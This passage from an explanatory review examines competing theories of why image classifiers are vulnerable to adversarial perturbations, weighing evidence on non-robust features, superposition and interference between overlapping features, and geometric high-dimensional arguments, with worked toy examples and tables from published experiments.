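| Attack images unrelated to the target | Images without a suitable part need larger perturbations | A suitable part is unnecessary |
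| Scramble the perturbation's spatial arrangement | The attack fails once the pieces leave the matching part | It depends on whether the feature has a fixed arrangement |

Transfer has received the most attention. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. This fits their theory, but five architectures is a small sample, and networks that resemble a ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for other reasons. The result also doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since networks could share a sensitivity to beaks as easily as to faint patterns.

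Attacks on images unrelated to the target class are more informative. In Nakkiran's experiments, PGD made the network output the chosen target for over 99% of CIFAR-10 images, which is evidence against a general need for a part that matches the target class. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set by starting from random noise, which has no parts, and changing it until a network's late activations matched those of a real image. The results still looked nothing like the real images, but a new network trained on them classified 45.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.7% when the process started from photographs. Patterns that predict a class therefore don't need an object to build on. *HINT*'s narrower claim, about some images, could still be true. Testing it would require comparing the smallest successful perturbation for images with and without a pointed part.

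Nobody appears to have published a direct test of scrambling. The nearest is the shift test by Park and colleagues described earlier, in which ordinary perturbations stopped working once they no longer lined up with their pictures. Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to the picture and perturbation together, and 95.1% of ordinary PGD images kept the target label. Only 3.9% of images from attacks built not to transfer kept it, and 85.7% went back to the source class. The two studies used different networks and datasets, but together their results suggest that the perturbation has to line up with the picture and not with fixed positions in the frame. The scattered pixels in the example of birds and mugs would fail Crawford and colleagues' test, because flipping the image would put them in the wrong places, so real non-robust features are probably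 more complex than those pixels. One would also expect the perturbation to have to line up with the picture if the attack altered a particular part of it.

A modified relabelling experiment could test more directly whether small bird-like shapes carry the information about the target. In one dataset, experimenters would confine each perturbation towards "bird" to the places that a bird classifier marks. In a second, they would confine it to other places on the same objects, with equal area and equal $L_2$ size. If the shapes do carry the information, a new network should learn to recognise clean birds much better from the first dataset than from the second.

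## Whether interference between overlapping features causes the vulnerability

An attack might make a network classify a mug as a bird by changing features unrelated to birds, if the network stores those features in directions that overlap with its direction for "bird". A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. Under superposition, a layer represents more than $d$ features, so some of their directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this interference. Gorton and Lewis think it may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that it is enough to cause them.

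### How unrelated features add up

Suppose a layer has a direction for "beak", and the next layer measures how much beak is present by projecting the activations onto it. Fifty other features, such as rust, brickwork and knitted wool, each have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with that direction, so each one present at strength 1 adds 0.1 to the beak reading. An ordinary picture might contain three of them, giving a false reading of 0.3. The network can avoid mistakes by ignoring any reading below 0.5.

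If an attacker raises all fifty features by 0.2, each adds only 0.02 to the beak reading, but together they add 1, as much as a real beak at full strength. The threshold does not stop this because training images hardly ever contain so many of these features at once. The small changes add up as they did in the earlier linear scorer, with features in place of pixels.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$ and then reconstruct the list. Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first reconstructed feature are $(1,0,0,0,\dots)$. With superposition, they are roughly $(1,\epsilon,-\epsilon,\epsilon,\dots)$, so an attacker can also change that feature through the other inputs.

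The strongest perturbation of a given length points in the direction of this row of weights, so its effect is proportional to the row's length. If $n$ feature directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, the squared lengths of the rows average at least $n/m$. With 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the best attack on one feature is therefore $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times as strong as it would be without overlap. In the experiments, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

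Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to speculate about how much superposition matters for real attacks. They found that adversarial training reduced superposition in these networks, but removing it completely required training against attacks whose norm was 80% of the input's.

### The best attack on a compressed classifier

Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best attack for a toy classifier. Its input has one block of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the input $x$ to $h=W_e x$, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and computes each logit as $z_c=w_c\cdot h$, where $w_c$ is the readout vector of class $c$.

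A perturbation $\delta$ changes the target's lead over the source by

$$(w_t-w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta.$$

For a fixed $L_2$ length, this product is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as the vector that multiplies it. The best perturbation is therefore

$$\delta^\star=\varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)}{\lVert W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)\rVert_2}.$$

In the trained networks, the encoder $W_e$ maps the evidence for each class to roughly the direction of that class's readout vector, so the attack changes the inputs for class $i$ in proportion to $w_i\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. This is zero for every class except the source and the target if all the readout vectors are at right angles, but when they overlap, the attack also changes the evidence for other classes.

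For example, let three classes share two dimensions, with the vectors $(0,1)$ for "mug", $(1,0)$ for "bird" and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ for "orange". Evidence for an orange then raises the "bird" logit and lowers the "mug" logit.

| Evidence for mug, bird, orange | Logits for mug, bird, orange |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.60, 0.40, −0.14 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.46, 0.54, 0.06 |

Adding a little evidence for an orange makes the network output "bird", although the input still contains more evidence for a mug than for anything else. The best attack has an $L_2$ length of just over 0.10 and changes all three inputs, the one for "orange" most. Without overlap, the attacker would need a length of 0.14, and by then the input would contain as much evidence for a bird as for a mug. The label would change only when the correct answer did, so the new label wouldn't be an error.

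### Toy results

Stevinson and colleagues compared PGD's perturbations with this formula. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about zero.

This agreement is weaker evidence of interference than it seems. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the target class's margin, and PGD follows gradients, so the two would agree even if no features overlapped.

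The experiments that varied the compression are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts changed the label while leaving the correct answer unchanged. As the compression increased, accuracy under attack fell:

| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
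| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension fall short of 100%, perhaps because they include inputs that the network would have misclassified anyway or whose correct answer changed. The number of classes also increases from left to right in each row, which could make the task easier to attack for other reasons. But the networks with 10 classes in 5 dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while those with 8 classes in 2 dimensions kept 11.1%, so the number of classes can't explain the whole drop.

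The theory also offers a reason why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting values on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its class vectors differently, and an attack on one fooled another 5% of the time. When classes were correlated in pairs, the success rate was 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement and the rate reached 98%.

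They also prove that two networks have the same best attacks if one's vectors are a rotated copy of the other's. But in this linear setting, such networks compute the same logits for every input, so they would share attacks whatever causes the vulnerability. The more informative finding is that correlations in the data can push separately trained networks towards the same arrangement of vectors.

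### Overlap at the output of image classifiers

To test the theory on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and trained them on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They compared each attack's predicted and observed effects on classes other than its source and target. The predicted effect on class $c$ is $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$, which depends only on the output weights. The observed effect is the product of the perturbation and the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the pixels. In one attack from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also pushed "horse" down and "ship" up.

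The table gives averages over five networks per width, with attacks limited to 2 brightness levels. Overlap is the mean absolute cosine similarity between class vectors.

| Width of the layer | Overlap | Correlation of predicted and observed side effects | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
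| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation is strong in the narrowest networks partly because, with a width of 2, two numbers determine all ten logits. A successful attack has to change those two numbers to favour the target class over the source class, and this largely fixes the logits of the other eight classes. The correlation therefore shows that overlap produces side effects, but not that the attack depends on them.

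The last column is the main difficulty for the theory, because reducing overlap at the output did not make these networks robust. Widening the layer cut the overlap by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only about 2 percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, it fell from 20% to 15%.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude from the same figures that the vulnerability isn't just a general weakness of low-capacity networks. As the layer widened, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack barely changed. Their conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that output overlap is the cause.

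The theory could still be correct if features overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not widen. The attacks may also have been too strong to reveal a difference, since accuracy was close to its minimum at every width. Repeating the test with a much smaller limit on perturbation size would help address this. Overlap may also be unusually easy to avoid on CIFAR-10, which has only 10 classes, whereas a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has to distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions.

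The side effects appear in other networks. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 in ResNet-50s, whose clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, so poor accuracy in narrow networks does not explain the trend. Stevinson and colleagues also removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation might accidentally create vulnerability, but given the CIFAR-10 table, a higher correlation does not mean that attacks succeed more easily.

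### Interventions in both directions

Gorton and Lewis tried to establish cause and effect by changing superposition and robustness in turn. They used the networks of Elhage and colleagues to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them.

First, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which features were present between 10% and 100% of the time. When features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into each dimension and were generally more vulnerable. The one clear exception was a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but one possible reason is that a feature in such a pair overlaps only with its partner, so an attacker can't use many others.

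Then they trained new networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks became more robust and packed fewer features into each dimension. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much overlap as the robust one. But the robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Apparently, either the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number, or adversarial training also helps in some other way.

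In a real network, Gorton and Lewis could vary only robustness. They used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, either without attacks or with attacks of $L_2$ length up to 1, 3 or 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version's activations, allowing 8, 16 or 32 features to be active at a time. The more robust the network, the smaller the reconstruction error. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because activations are harder to reconstruct when a layer contains more features and those features overlap more.

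Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. Adversarial training may make activations vary along fewer dimensions, because it discourages a network from using faint patterns. Such activations are easier to compress by any method, whether or not the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations using each network's own mean and standard deviation, which corrects for their overall size but not for how many dimensions they vary along. Repeating the comparison with principal component analysis would show whether the improvement is specific to sparse features.

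Even with a perfect measure of superposition, the ResNet-18 experiment would show only how robustness affects superposition. Nobody has tested the reverse by reducing superposition throughout a real network to see whether the network becomes robust. The set-up is also unclear, because the paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which match a ResNet-50 rather than a ResNet-18.

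Gorton and Lewis's count of active features, described earlier, is separate evidence. They corrected its figure in September 2025 after finding that a plotting bug had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. In the corrected figure, the count nearly triples in the last stage under PGD.

### More features and more robustness

If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every case. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* and found that it often fails.

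They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer uses its features. Let $p_i$ be feature $i$'s share of all the activation over many images. The number of "effective features" is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$. If one has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

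Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to 100% in small networks that separated two classes, and reduced it by up to 60% in networks that separated ten. Wider networks tended to gain features, and narrower ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers. The deep layers no longer gained features when the network was a quarter of its normal width.

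A network can become more robust while its deep layers seem to hold more features in the same number of dimensions. This is hard to reconcile with the simple theory that more overlap between features makes a network more vulnerable. A more careful version could still be true, because extra features help an attacker only if small pixel changes can activate them. If the early layers of a robust network pass on less of the perturbation, features in the deep layers can overlap more without making the network more vulnerable.

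Bereska and colleagues note that the measure can give different counts for the same network depending on the autoencoder's settings, and that a larger dictionary may split one feature into several. They recommend using it for comparisons rather than as a literal count. Their deep-layer result seems to conflict with the reconstruction errors of Gorton and Lewis for the same type of network, though the datasets differ. At least one of the two proxies may be measuring something other than superposition.

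### Vulnerability without superposition

Some classifiers are vulnerable even though they have no superposition. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s, and the attack fooled it almost every time. This classifier has no hidden layer and computes a single weighted sum of hundreds of pixels, so it has no overlapping features to exploit.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted. Stevinson and colleagues see their theory as a refinement of it, in which linearity lets small changes add up and overlap between features determines which changes are most effective. This is a reasonable way to combine the two explanations, but it doesn't establish how much of the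 vulnerability would remain without the overlap.

Geometric theories start from the number of dimensions. A linear classifier with weights $w$ and no constant changes its output at a distance of $|w\cdot x|/\lVert w\rVert$ from the image $x$. If $w$ points in a random direction in $n$ dimensions, this distance is typically about

$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt n}.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is 388. A change with a vector length 1/388 of the image's can therefore be enough. If the values are typically around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, this amounts to a third of a brightness level per value.

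Crossing a nearby decision boundary causes an error only if the correct answer stays the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that when the classifier and the correct rule are both linear, adversarial examples exist if the image is farther from the correct boundary than from the classifier's. They can also exist when the image is not farther from the correct boundary, if the angle between the two boundaries is large. The vulnerability in this case depends on the mismatch between the two rules' directions, and neither direction has to contain overlapping features.

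In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, Daniely (2025) extended the distance argument to deep networks with random weights. The proof uses the fact that in a high-dimensional space, almost every point is close to any set that fills a sizeable fraction of the space. If a network gives each of two answers for a sizeable fraction of the rotated versions of an input, nearly every version is close to one with the other answer. The argument doesn't provide a way to find that nearby version.

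Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step finds one, with probability at least 95% over the random weights. For typical inputs, the step is of order $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt n$, about as short as possible. The main idea, in a slightly simplified form that follows the gradient continuously, has four steps:

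1. The network's output, whose sign is the answer, is probably no larger than some constant $a$.
2. The gradient at the input probably has a length of at least some constant $C$.
3. Within a distance of $2a/C$ from the input, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays above $2C/3$.
4. Following the gradient for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore changes the output by at least $\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}$. This is more than $a$, so the sign flips.

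These constants don't grow with the size of the image, but the length of the image does, so the relative change is smaller for larger images.

"Most" in the title refers to networks with random weights, not to networks in use. A random network has learned no features, so the theorem shows that small perturbations can change an output without interference between learned features. But such a network doesn't classify images correctly to begin with, and training can push its outputs much further from zero. The proof also assumes two classes, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes the standard ReLU. Every layer, including the input, must have enough channels for the size of the image, and a photograph has only three. The theorem suggests that networks are normally vulnerable before training, but it doesn't show how much of that vulnerability remains afterward.

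### What the changed features should look like

The geometric theories predict little about the content of a perturbation, but superposition predicts that the features an attack changes may have nothing visible in common with the target. In the first example, the attack created a false beak from rust, brickwork and wool. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why perturbations look like noise, since dozens of faint, unrelated patterns laid over one another would have no recognisable shape.

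Connections between layers can be just as meaningless. When two layers both hold features in superposition, some of the weights between them are by-products of the overlap, according to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of neural networks. For example, a network might have a positive weight from a "brickwork" feature to a "beak" feature that never helped it recognise anything.

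Interference between overlapping features would fit Dong and colleagues' finding that attacked images which activate the same neuron tend to have nothing visible in common. It is also another possible explanation for the *HINT* maps, in which a bird classifier responds to car wheels and to the pointed part of an attacked mug. Each response may come from overlap between two feature directions.

The prediction isn't strict, because features don't overlap at random. In the vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues studied, classes that look alike tended to have similar vectors, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to other classes. An attack towards "cat" could therefore work partly through dog-like features, which do resemble the target.

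Gorton and Lewis also apply the theory to the relabelling experiment, in which a network trained on attacked, relabelled images learned to recognise clean ones. They suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. This explanation is incomplete, because learning to associate rust and brickwork with "bird" would not help a network recognise clean photographs of birds, which contain neither. It works only if the new network develops similar overlaps, so that the same perturbation also activates the new network's own direction for "bird". That is possible when both networks learn from similar data, but Gorton and Lewis did not test it.

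A direct test would use a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of the classifier. People would label the autoencoder's features from clean photographs, without knowing which features the attack changes. The experimenter would then perturb the photograph of the mug so that the classifier labels it "bird", and cancel only the changes to features that people had judged unrelated to birds. If the label returned to "coffee mug", and cancelling equally large changes to bird-related features had less effect, the attack would depend on unrelated features, as the superposition theory predicts.
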